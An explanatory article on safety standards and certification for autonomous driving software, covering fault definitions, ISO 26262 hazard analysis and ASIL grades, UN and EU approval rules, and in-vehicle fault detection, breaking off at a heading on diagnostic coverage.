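# Safety standards and certification for autonomous driving software: how faults must be found and fixed

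## What counts as a fault in driving software, and who makes the rules?

Safety standards and certification for autonomous driving software are the technical standards, laws and approval procedures for software that drives a car without a human driver. They set out how a manufacturer should search for dangerous faults before sale, how the vehicle must respond when a fault appears on the road, and who must investigate and correct it afterwards. The main technical standard, ISO 26262, was first published in 2011 and adapts a more general standard for safety-related electronics to road vehicles. Laws came later, with the European Union adopting its first approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 and a United Nations forum approving the first global rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

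A car can hit something because a part broke, because a programmer made a mistake, or because every part worked as its designers intended but the design could not handle that stretch of road. People call all of these faults in everyday speech, but the standards separate them because engineers look for each in a different way.

### The driving task and who performs it

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's law on approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, defines the "dynamic driving task" that the software takes over. The task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and reacting to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. The regulation divides the task into operational functions, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane, and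 tactical functions, such as deciding to overtake. It originally distinguished them by time scale, with milliseconds for operational functions and seconds for tactical ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced the time scales with descriptions of the work but did not change the definitions of fault and failure.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task continuously within an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as road type, area, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, at speeds below 60 km/h, when there is no snow. If that taxi skids on snow, an investigator will want to know why it was driving outside its ODD.

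*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International and usually cited as J3016, ranks automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The levels describe features rather than vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so one car may have a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking function.

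The important boundary for faults is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system does part of the driving while a driver does the rest and supervises. This is how Level 2 systems are described in Regulation No. 171 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the vehicle-rules forum. From Level 3 upwards, the system is an automated driving system (ADS). UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to drive instead of the driver and to "manage all situations including failures", according to the copy published by MarkLines, an industry information service. A Level 3 feature can still ask a person to take over, but at Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle has to reach safety without that help.

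An automated car usually reaches safety by stopping. EU law uses the term minimal risk condition (MRC) for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, since a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway can still be hit. The new UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead, and British officials still listed its definition as an open question in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects the negotiators' papers.

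### Fault, error and failure

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives the ISO 26262 definitions for the stages of a malfunction. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested. The EU regulation defines fault and failure in nearly the same words, and adds that a fault may concern hardware or software.

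In a hypothetical delivery van, a camera sends the computer a new picture many times a second, and the software marks each pedestrian's position on an internal map. The software should discard old positions when a picture arrives late, but a programmer forgot to write that check. The missing check is the fault. It does no harm for months because late pictures are rare. Then a picture arrives a full second late, and the map still places a woman at the kerb when she has already stepped into the road. That wrong position is the error. The van keeps its speed instead of braking for her, which is the failure.

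Engineers can break this sequence by finding and adding the missing check. They can also catch the error while the fault is still unknown, for instance by comparing the camera's map with a radar's, so that the van slows down in time. Working backwards to the cause is harder, because a van that did not brake may have a missing check, a worn valve, or a camera dazzled by the sun. In the last case, it may have no fault at all in the ISO sense.

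### Broken, wrong, or not good enough

Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at 30 km/h, and its computer stores the target speed as eight binary digits, 00011110. A stray particle strikes the memory chip and flips the digit worth 64, which changes the target speed to 94 km/h. This is a random hardware fault. It doesn't affect the identical car behind, and nobody can predict when the next flip will happen. But across a large fleet, flips are regular enough for engineers to estimate the chip's failure rate and design protection for it, such as memory that corrects single wrong digits.

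Now suppose the memory is sound, but a map supplier delivers speed limits in kilometres per hour and a routine in the car treats them as miles per hour. A limit of 50 km/h becomes 50 mph, or about 80 km/h. Every car with that software release makes the same mistake wherever it uses those limits, until someone corrects the routine. This is a systematic fault, meaning one with a definite cause in specification, design or production. A failure rate for the part is of little use here, and a second computer running the same routine would produce the same wrong number. All software bugs are systematic faults, including those that seem to come and go. The delivery van's bug looked random because pictures arrived late at random times.

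The last case involves no bug and no broken part. A pale trailer crosses the road ahead under a bright sky. The camera works as specified and the code runs as written, but the system does not distinguish the trailer from the sky. This weakness is a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. The pale trailer against the bright sky is the triggering condition that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

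ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of ISO 26262, covers the flipped digit and the wrong conversion. It addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, including random hardware failures and systematic failures, and expressly excludes a system's nominal performance. The trailer case therefore falls under another standard, ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). EU law covers both kinds of problem in one regulation but keeps them separate, as "functional safety" and "operational safety". Operational safety includes missed detections, fog, shadows, low sun and foreseeable misuse.

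Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. Possenti and colleagues sort problems with cameras, radar and LiDAR (laser ranging) into three groups by origin: hardware, calibration and software faults, which meet the strict ISO 26262 definition; environmental effects, which belong to SOTIF; and "synergistic" faults, where several causes combine. A worn lens that scatters light only when the sun is low would be a synergistic fault, and a team that analyses hardware and performance separately could miss it. Learned software is even harder to classify. If a neural network misses the trailer because its training pictures contained too few trailers, one engineer may call that a development mistake and another a performance limit. ISO issued a separate specification for such software, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024.

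Deliberate attacks have separate rules, the standard ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155, because failure rates and lists of road conditions are a poor guide to the danger. An attacker chooses when to strike and adapts to the defences.

### Unreasonable risk

These rules usually require the absence of "unreasonable risk", and none requires a car that never causes harm. A chip's failure rate can be very low but not zero, no test programme contains every scene a car will meet, and other people can drive into a vehicle that does everything right. Requiring zero risk would effectively ban automated driving, while human drivers, who also crash, would keep driving.

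"Unreasonable risk" has no single meaning. The vocabulary of ISO 26262 defines it as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context, which leaves someone else to set the threshold. Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The new UN rules use a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard. As worded, the EU and UN tests differ, because actual manual driving includes tired and distracted drivers, whom the UN standard excludes.

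The draft UN text also sets no single fixed performance threshold for the comparison, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary. A proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers are to explain how they determine and apply it, and no approach counts as better than another. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same rule with quite different calculations, and the authority would have to judge whether each one is sound.

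One crash with a pale trailer would prove that a functional insufficiency exists. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on how often such scenes occur, how well a human driver would have handled them, and how severe the resulting harm is.

### Standards, regulations, laws and guidance

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Its committees of experts write voluntary standards, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from ISO 26262.

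Governments adopt UN regulations under a treaty, the 1958 Agreement, and each regulation binds the countries that apply it. The most important one here is No. 185, on approving vehicles with regard to their ADS, which is still a draft. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected the June 2026 rules to enter into force in roughly a month. Even then, the regulation does not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not yet apply it.

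Its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, belongs to a second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada. Twelve parties, among them the US, China, the EU and the UK, established it by consensus vote on 24 June 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The GTR does not regulate anyone directly. Each party is expected to start its own process for bringing some or all of the text into national rules, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A party that decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and explains why.

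An authority can enforce national law against a manufacturer, or EU law in the EU's member states. Either kind of law may adopt a UN regulation on its own terms. For example, the European Commission notes that the technical requirements of Regulation No. 171 apply voluntarily in the EU, "if fitted". Guidance explains rules but creates no duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the UN forum is preparing an interpretation document for the two ADS texts, with explanations and examples but no new obligations. The version in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was a draft, with a revision due in September 2026.

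A voluntary standard can nevertheless acquire legal weight. Sometimes a regulation cites it, as No. 171 cites J3016 to explain which systems it covers. More often the route is approval practice. An authority that has to judge whether a system is safe needs evidence in a form its assessors can follow, and a manufacturer that has worked to ISO 26262 has records of that kind. In June 2026 the trade associations of carmakers and suppliers described the new UN rules as based on a safety case approach and "established international standards". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

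Contracts can also make a standard binding. A carmaker that buys a braking computer can require compliance with ISO 26262 in the purchase agreement, and a supplier that then skips a required analysis is in breach, even if no law requires that analysis. After a crash, an injured person may cite a standard in court as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, and the manufacturer may cite its compliance. Neither argument necessarily settles the case, because judges in different countries give standards different weight, and a product that meets a standard may still be legally defective.

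### Approval before sale, or enforcement after it

Countries also differ on when the state examines a vehicle. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the two systems. Under type approval, which the EU, Japan and South Korea use, the manufacturer submits a vehicle type to an authority and may sell it only once the authority has approved it. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise that approval. Under self-certification, which Canada and the United States use, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the applicable standards and puts them on sale, though the authority can step in later.

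Under type approval, an assessor has a chance to find the bug that confuses kilometres with miles before any customer buys the car. The assessor may still miss it, because assessors examine the manufacturer's documents and a selection of tests rather than every line of code. Under self-certification, the authority is more likely to first learn of the bug from a complaint, a crash report or a notice from the manufacturer.

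No federal safety rule for ADS was in force in the US as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. Existing federal standards cover the rest of the vehicle, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to designs with an ADS. A US manufacturer can therefore self-certify its brakes and lamps, but has no federal standard against which to certify the driving itself. Faults in the driving software fall largely under the general duty to recall and remedy safety defects, which dates from a 1966 statute. In July 2026 NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance on ADS, and it is taking comments until July 2027.

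Both systems are mixed in practice. EU type-approval law also provides for surveillance of vehicles already on the market. The EU at first limited each type of driverless car to 1,500 registrations a year, and in March 2026 the Commission started to lift that limit, beginning with automated valet parking. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. Britain applies UN regulations, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate national authorisation for cars that drive themselves. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party that China was working in January 2026 on a national regulation based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

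### The main instruments

The table is current as of early December 2026. It also includes UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, because manufacturers often use updates to correct faults.

| Instrument | Legal status | Date | Stage of a fault's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Voluntary standard | Revised April 2021 | None directly; supplies the levels |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Second edition December 2018; ISO plans a revision | Hazard analysis, prevention and detection of malfunctions |
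| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Voluntary standard | 2022 | Search for functional insufficiencies, before and after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | 2024 | Development and monitoring of learned software |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (lane keeping) | Binding where a country applies it | In force January 2021 | Response in the vehicle; approval |
| UN Regulation No. 156 (software updates) | Binding where a country applies it | In force January 2021 | Correction by software update |
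| UN Regulation No. 185 (ADS) | Draft; objection period open | Notified 30 July 2026 | Response in the vehicle, approval, monitoring and reporting |
| GTR No. 26 (ADS) | Established; needs national rules to take effect | 24 June 2026 | As No. 185, with assessment left to national systems |
| UN interpretation document | Draft guidance | 2026 | Explains the two UN texts on ADS |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | EU law in force | August 2022; amended March 2026 | Response in the vehicle, approval, reporting in service |
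| Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | EU law in force | May 2018 | Approval, market surveillance and recall |
| US vehicle safety statute | National law in force | 1966, with later amendments | Defect investigation, recall and remedy |
| NHTSA guidance on ADS | Voluntary guidance, under revision | Comments opened 31 July 2026 | Proposed topics run from safety management to monitoring in service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | National law; relies on further regulations for detail | 2024 | Authorisation, monitoring in use, investigation of incidents |
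| China's national ADS regulation | In preparation in January 2026 | 2026 | Expected to follow GTR No. 26, with more detail |

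## How does ISO 26262 search for hazards and set the rigour of software work?

ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard about malfunctions. Before anyone writes code, engineers work out which malfunctions could hurt someone, and how badly, in a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). HARA produces a grade from A to D, called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and grades closer to D require stricter development and checking.

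### From the item to the safety goal

Part 3 of ISO 26262 begins with the item definition. An item is the system, or group of systems, that performs a vehicle function such as braking. Engineers write down what the item does, where its boundary lies and what it needs from other systems. A carelessly drawn boundary can leave a hazard that no team examines. For example, if the brake team takes the camera's output for granted and the camera team regards braking as another team's item, neither will consider what happens when an image arrives late.

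The boundary of an item has become harder to draw. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, notes that the standard was developed around separate systems such as brakes and steering, while newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. Ward, who heads functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, says that deciding what now counts as the item is one of the standard's open challenges.

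The team then lists malfunctions, often using a hazard and operability study, which applies a set of guidewords to each function. The team considers what would happen if the function were absent, too strong, too weak, early, late, reversed, stuck or active without a request. For the function "brake when the road ahead is blocked", the malfunctions include no braking, weak braking, late braking and braking on a clear road. The team does not yet need to know whether a chip or a bug would cause them. NHTSA used this technique, along with several others, when it analysed an automated lane-centring system under ISO 26262. It also used the results to develop possible test scenarios.

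The team combines each malfunction with driving situations, because the danger depends on the situation. Lost braking, for example, matters little at walking pace in an empty car park. Each combination is called a hazardous event, and the team rates the event, not the malfunction alone, for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, regardless of how likely the malfunction is. The percentages below come from the standard's informative annex, so they are guidance.

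| Class | Severity of harm | Exposure to the situation | Controllability by the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: at least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normal: 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium: 1% to 10% | Difficult or impossible: under 90% can |
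| 4 | (not used) | High: over 10% | (not used) |

The ASIL comes from a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives "QM", for quality management, which means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. If any of the three numbers is zero, the event needs no ASIL. A potentially fatal event can therefore get a low grade if the situation is rare or people can easily avoid the harm.

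Finally, the team writes a safety goal for each event that has an ASIL. A safety goal is a plainly worded requirement on the whole vehicle, such as "avoid unintended loss of braking". If one goal covers several events, it takes the highest ASIL among them.

### A lost braking demand in city traffic

For example, a Level 2 assistant might control a car's speed in town while a driver supervises. Its software calculates how hard to brake and sends that demand to the brake controller. In the hazardous event, the demand disappears as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h.

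A pedestrian struck at close to that speed may well die, so severity is S3. Driving towards people or stopped traffic takes up more than a tenth of the car's time in town, so exposure is E4. The brake pedal still works and the driver should be watching. The team judges that more than 90% but fewer than 99% of drivers would brake in time, so controllability is C2. The three ratings add up to 9, which makes the event ASIL C. The safety goal might read: "While the assistant is active, the car shall not lose a braking demand needed to avoid a collision."

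Changing any one rating by one class moves the grade:

| Change to the example | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| More than one driver in ten would react too late | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The assistant works only at low speed, so victims would probably survive | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| The assistant works only where crossings and queues are uncommon | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |

Two analysts who disagree slightly about human reactions will therefore disagree about the grade. A team under pressure could also get a lower grade by dividing situations so finely that every event looks rare. "City driving" is common, for example, but "city driving at dusk, in rain, with a cyclist on the left" is rare. The standard forbids a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately. It also has the team rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms. The team cannot use the assistant's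 alarm to justify a C1 rating, because the grade determines how dependable that alarm must be.

Schrade's HARA of a fully electromechanical brake, which has no hydraulic system to fall back on, found that the system must also guarantee low decelerations with ASIL D, the highest grade. Unintended hard braking on a clear road needs its own safety goal because the car behind may not stop. The two goals conflict because software that brakes at every doubtful signal helps meet the first but makes the second harder to meet.

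Suppliers often advertise an "ASIL D" chip or operating system. Strictly, the grade applies to a safety goal and the requirements that follow from it, and Ward complains that people too readily use the term without that context. A component developed to ASIL D standards can still be unsuitable for a particular use.

### How the grade reaches the code

Part 6 of the standard covers software. A safety goal such as "do not lose the braking demand" is too vague to program, so engineers break it down in stages. In the example, they might first require the car to detect a lost demand and slow down safely, and then require the assistant to send a numbered message to the brake controller every 20 milliseconds. The software safety requirement might then be that the controller detects three missing numbers in a row and starts a defined braking response. A programmer can implement this requirement,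 and a tester can check it by deleting messages.

The team then designs the architecture by dividing the software into components and deciding how they exchange data, how much time each one gets and what happens when one stops. An important property is freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one component cannot cause another to violate a safety requirement. For example, a music player that shares a computer with the braking software must not be able to overwrite the braking software's memory or use up the processor time it needs.

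In unit design and implementation, programmers write the individual routines under a coding guideline. ISO gives MISRA C, a set of rules for the C programming language, as an example. These rules exclude legal constructs that easily lead to mistakes, such as assigning a value inside a condition where the programmer probably meant to compare two values. Defensive techniques include checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing. A static analysis tool can search the code for rule violations and suspicious patterns without running it.

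Testers also run each unit against its requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Suppose a routine brakes if a person is in the car's path and is either close or approaching fast. One test in which the car brakes can execute every statement. Branch coverage needs a second test, in which the car does not brake. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes at least four of the eight possible combinations of conditions.

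The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each practice:

| Practice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe subset of the programming language | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Style guides | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Defensive implementation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Requirements-based unit tests | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
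| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended" and one means "recommended". According to ISO, some entries in such tables are cumulative, and a team that claims compliance must apply all of them or give a rationale for not doing so. Other entries are alternatives, as with the three coverage measures, and the team chooses a suitable combination and justifies it. It may also use methods that are not in the table. Agile development is acceptable, but not as a reason to skip safety measures or documentation. The standard mostly specifies what a team has to achieve and lets the team decide how, but Ward still sees a "tick box" mentality in the industry.

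After the unit tests, the team combines the units and tests their interfaces, then tests the complete embedded software against its safety requirements. These later stages can catch bugs that unit tests miss, such as the one that treats kilometres per hour as miles per hour. If the programmer believed that the map used miles per hour, the unit tests probably contain the same mistake, and the routine passes them with full coverage. An integration test with real map data would show a car doing 80 km/h on a 50 km/h street.

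Traceability links each safety goal through its requirements to a piece of the design, a unit of code and a test. The links can be followed in both directions, so a reviewer can spot a requirement that has no test, or code that serves no requirement. But the delivery van that failed to discard late pictures could still pass this review. If nobody wrote a requirement about late pictures, no link is broken, and coverage can reach 100% because a missing check has no lines to execute.

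### What the safety analyses can find

Safety analyses, which examine a design for ways it could fail, are the main way to find missing requirements. ISO 26262 calls for these analyses at several levels, including the software architecture.

Fault tree analysis starts from the bad outcome and works down. An analyst writes "car does not brake for pedestrian" at the top of the tree and the possible causes below it: the software computed no braking demand, the demand was lost on the way, or the brake controller did not act on it. An "or" gate means that any one cause is enough, and an "and" gate means that several must occur together. The finished tree shows where a single software error would defeat the safety goal, so the team knows where to add an independent check. A coding mistake such as a wrong sign appears only as a box labelled "software computes wrong value", so someone else has to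 inspect the code to find it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst imagines each component's output missing, late, frozen or wrong, then traces the effect through the vehicle. FMEA has a good chance of catching the delivery van's problem, because "camera picture late" is an obvious failure mode, and an analyst who traced it would find a pedestrian in the wrong place on the map and then the missing requirement. It is weaker on combinations of failures, because analysts usually consider one at a time. It can also miss a logic error in a component whose output looks plausible.

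Dependent failure analysis checks whether two elements fail independently, as fault trees often assume. Suppose a main braking channel and its backup each fail on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. If just 1% of the failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a shared power supply, both fail about once in a million trips, roughly a hundred times as often. The shared portion can be far larger in software, because copies of a routine have the same bugs. Analysts look for shared code, compilers, libraries, map data and specifications, and for failures in one component that cause another to fail. They can miss a dependence that nobody thought of, such as two separate teams misreading an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

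Independence also has commercial value, because Part 9, which sets the rules on dependent failures, allows a team to split a safety requirement between redundant elements and give each a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, but the elements must be sufficiently independent, or the split only makes the work less rigorous.

All three analyses look for malfunctions, so they may miss a camera that works as specified but cannot see a pale trailer. Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, guidance from an open-source driving software project, therefore uses fault trees and FMEA for its ISO 26262 work. It uses scenarios and triggering conditions to analyse the limits of the system's capabilities.

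### Why software gets no failure rate

Engineers can quantify a fault tree for hardware. ISO's current draft of Part 5 includes an evaluation of how random hardware failures could violate a safety goal, and the 2018 edition sets a target for ASIL D of fewer than one such violation in 100 million hours. ISO lists no similar calculation for software in the scope of Part 6.

Software faults are systematic. How often a fault causes a failure depends on the roads, the weather and the rest of the car, so a rate measured in Phoenix may not apply in Oslo. Each update also changes the software that engineers measured.

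Testing cannot easily establish the failure rate either. If software runs for *T* hours without a failure, and conditions stay the same, a company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. To show a rate below one failure per 100 million hours, it would need 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need to run day and night for more than three years with no change to the software.

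Some reliability engineers estimate software failure rates. They reasonably argue that inputs arrive at random even if the code is deterministic. ISO 26262 allows only limited use of such field experience. The draft of Part 8 that ISO has put to a vote keeps the "proven in use" argument, which lets a company rely on the service record of an existing product. This argument is of little help for new driving software that is updated often.

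An ASIL is therefore a measure of effort, and nobody can convert it into crashes per million kilometres. ASIL D software has been through the strictest process in the standard, which is expected to leave fewer dangerous faults.

### Controllability without a driver

The C2 rating in the worked example depended on a driver with a foot near the brake. If the same software drives a van with nobody at the wheel, analysts usually assume C3. The lost braking demand is then rated S3, E4 and C3, which raises it from ASIL C to ASIL D.

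This convention is simple and cautious, and it gives no credit for a backup system that may not work. It also makes the rating coarser, because with C fixed at 3, every potentially fatal event in a common situation is rated ASIL D, whether the van would roll gently towards a kerb or head straight into a queue.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed evidence for controllability. The proposal is research and is not part of the standard. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, but write in a personal capacity. The paper argues that the idea of avoiding harm in time still makes sense without a driver if we consider what takes the driver's place. Inside the vehicle, this is the fallback system, while people outside have to anticipate what the vehicle will do.

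Shinde and colleagues call the first quality transferability, the ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault becomes dangerous. It runs from T0, a seamless transfer to fully redundant equipment, to T3, no usable fallback. Engineers would measure it by injecting faults and recording how quickly the vehicle detects them, how soon the fallback starts, where the vehicle stops and how often it succeeds. They also compare the designed fallback with the one that works on a given road. A van designed to pull over onto the shoulder (T1) may only be able to stop in its lane (T2) where parked cars block the shoulder. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the van off such roads.

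Predictability, the second quality, is how well other road users can tell what the vehicle will do before they must commit to a response. The proposal calls for monitoring four things: whether the motion fits what people expect in that setting, whether the intention is clear early enough, whether signals and movements agree, and whether the vehicle jerks or brakes without a visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 (good) to P3 (bad). If a pedestrian will step off the kerb in two seconds and needs 0.8 seconds to respond, the van's intention has to be clear within 1.2 seconds.

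The two classes combine into one controllability figure:

*C*<sub>u</sub> = min(3, *T* + Δ<sub>P</sub>)

The penalty Δ<sub>P</sub> is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A van with a reliable fallback (T1) and fairly predictable motion (P1) scores 1. If its motion is unpredictable (P3), it scores 3, the same as a van with no fallback.

If a score of 1 were entered directly into the ASIL table, the lost braking demand would drop from ASIL D to ASIL B. Shinde and colleagues rule this out, saying that the new figure supplements the normal C rating and does not relax the ASIL. They also warn against counting the same fallback twice, once to lower the risk and again as the safety measure that deals with it. But they also write that the figure should inform the C rating and that a low value goes with a lower ASIL, so it is not obvious what an assessor should do with a low score.

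The evidence also takes many tests to gather. By the same statistics as before, a claim of 99% success at 95% confidence needs about 300 fault injections without a failed fallback. A claim of 99.99% needs about 30,000, and each claim covers only one family of faults in one set of driving conditions. The class thresholds have not yet been calibrated against real hazardous events, and the paper presents its formula as an illustration, one of three it considers. It adds that a company should not train its software to score well on predictability and then offer the same score as safety evidence.

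Predictability also fits awkwardly into an analysis of malfunctions. A van that has stopped at a crossing a thousand times is highly predictable, so a pedestrian may step out in front of it on the day its braking demand is lost. The measure is more informative about normal driving, and the paper itself links it to the SOTIF standard.

They may also overstate the gap in ISO 26262. They quote a definition of controllability that mentions only the driver's reactions, but the standard's vocabulary refers to the "persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. An analyst may therefore already consider whether a pedestrian could jump out of the way. Few pedestrians could avoid a van travelling at 50 km/h, so the rating would usually be C3 anyway.

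### The current edition and the next one

Companies today use the 2018 edition. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. Work on a third edition is well advanced, but published timetables differ. In January 2024 Ward expected it in the last quarter of 2027. In July 2026 *Automotive Standards Update*, an overview by the consultancy Omnex, gave the second quarter of 2028, with the ballot on the draft international standard at the end of 2027.

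ISO opened that ballot on 14 October 2026, about a year earlier than Omnex expected. It covers at least Parts 5, 8 and 10 and runs for 12 weeks, so it should close in early January 2027. Publication before 2028 now looks possible, but national bodies may ask for substantial changes, and the most recent published forecast is still 2028.

The structure is changing too. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives Part 3 the new title "Product development at the item level" in place of "Concept phase". Omnex lists gaps for the committees to address, including the handover between car and driver, rare combinations of events and the validation of machine learning. The new edition will not by itself reopen old approvals, because the drafts that ISO has put to a vote exempt systems already in production or under development when it appears. The drafts also provide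 a tailored process for later changes to those systems.

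## How must a vehicle detect its own faults while driving?

Careful development reduces the number of bugs, but some get through, and hardware such as a memory chip can still fail while the car is moving. The car therefore has to check itself as it drives. ISO 26262, a voluntary standard, uses the term "safety mechanism" for a technical measure that detects or controls such faults. EU law makes self-diagnosis a condition of approval for fully automated vehicles.

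### Checks that run while the car moves

A watchdog is a timer that the software must reset at regular intervals. If the braking software gets stuck in an endless loop, it stops resetting the timer, and the watchdog restarts the computer or starts a backup. A watchdog offers little protection when the software calculates the wrong braking force but still resets the timer on time.

Redundant computation can catch wrong results. In dual-core lockstep, two identical processor cores run the same instructions while a comparator checks for differences. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026), an analytical overview without experiments, calls lockstep the dominant mechanism for ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262. It also describes "safety islands", separate cores that supervise the main computers and control the switch to an emergency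 state.

The vehicle also needs to protect its memory. An error-correcting code does this by storing a few extra bits with each value. The common kind can repair one wrong bit and detect two. It would repair the flipped bit that turned a target speed of 30 km/h into 94 before the software read the value. For messages between computers, the sender adds a running number and a checksum. The receiver can then detect lost messages from gaps in the numbers and corrupted messages from checksums that don't match.

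A plausibility check compares a value with another measurement or with what is physically possible. A car cannot accelerate from 50 to 90 km/h in a tenth of a second, so the software can reject speed readings that show such a jump. In an example from ISO's vocabulary, a system compares two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state.

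Comparing two components doesn't reveal a fault when both fail in the same way, which ISO calls a common mode failure. Two temperature sensors that drift by the same amount still give matching readings, and two lockstep cores that fail identically still produce matching outputs.

### How quickly the car must react

A check is useful only if it works in time. ISO 26262 calls the time from a fault to the resulting hazardous event the fault tolerant time interval. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must together take less time than that:

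detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

During a 100-millisecond delay, a car travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 3.6 metres at 130 km/h.

The braking assistant described earlier sends a numbered message every 20 milliseconds, and the brake controller responds when three in a row are missing, so detection takes about 60 milliseconds. If the brakes need another 150 milliseconds to respond, the total is 210 milliseconds, during which the car travels 2.9 metres. Suppose the car can travel at most 4 metres before braking and still stop before the pedestrian crossing. The fault tolerant time interval is then 288 milliseconds, and the design fits within it. If a later redesign sends the message through another computer that adds 100 milliseconds, every part still works, but the total rises to 310 milliseconds and exceeds the interval.

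The controller waits 40 milliseconds after the first missing message before responding, because brief electrical interference can destroy a single message, and a car that brakes hard each time this happens may be hit from behind. Time spent confirming a fault counts as detection time.

Some checks run only periodically. Semiconductor Engineering's glossary *ISO 26262* calls the time between two runs the diagnostic test interval. A fault that appears just after a test may go undetected until the next one, so a memory test that runs every ten seconds cannot by itself protect a function that has only 288 milliseconds.

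Combining many small computers into one central computer can shorten communication delays. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, it also creates a single point of failure, which designers have to offset, for example with redundant hardware or software.

### Diagnostic coverage and latent faults

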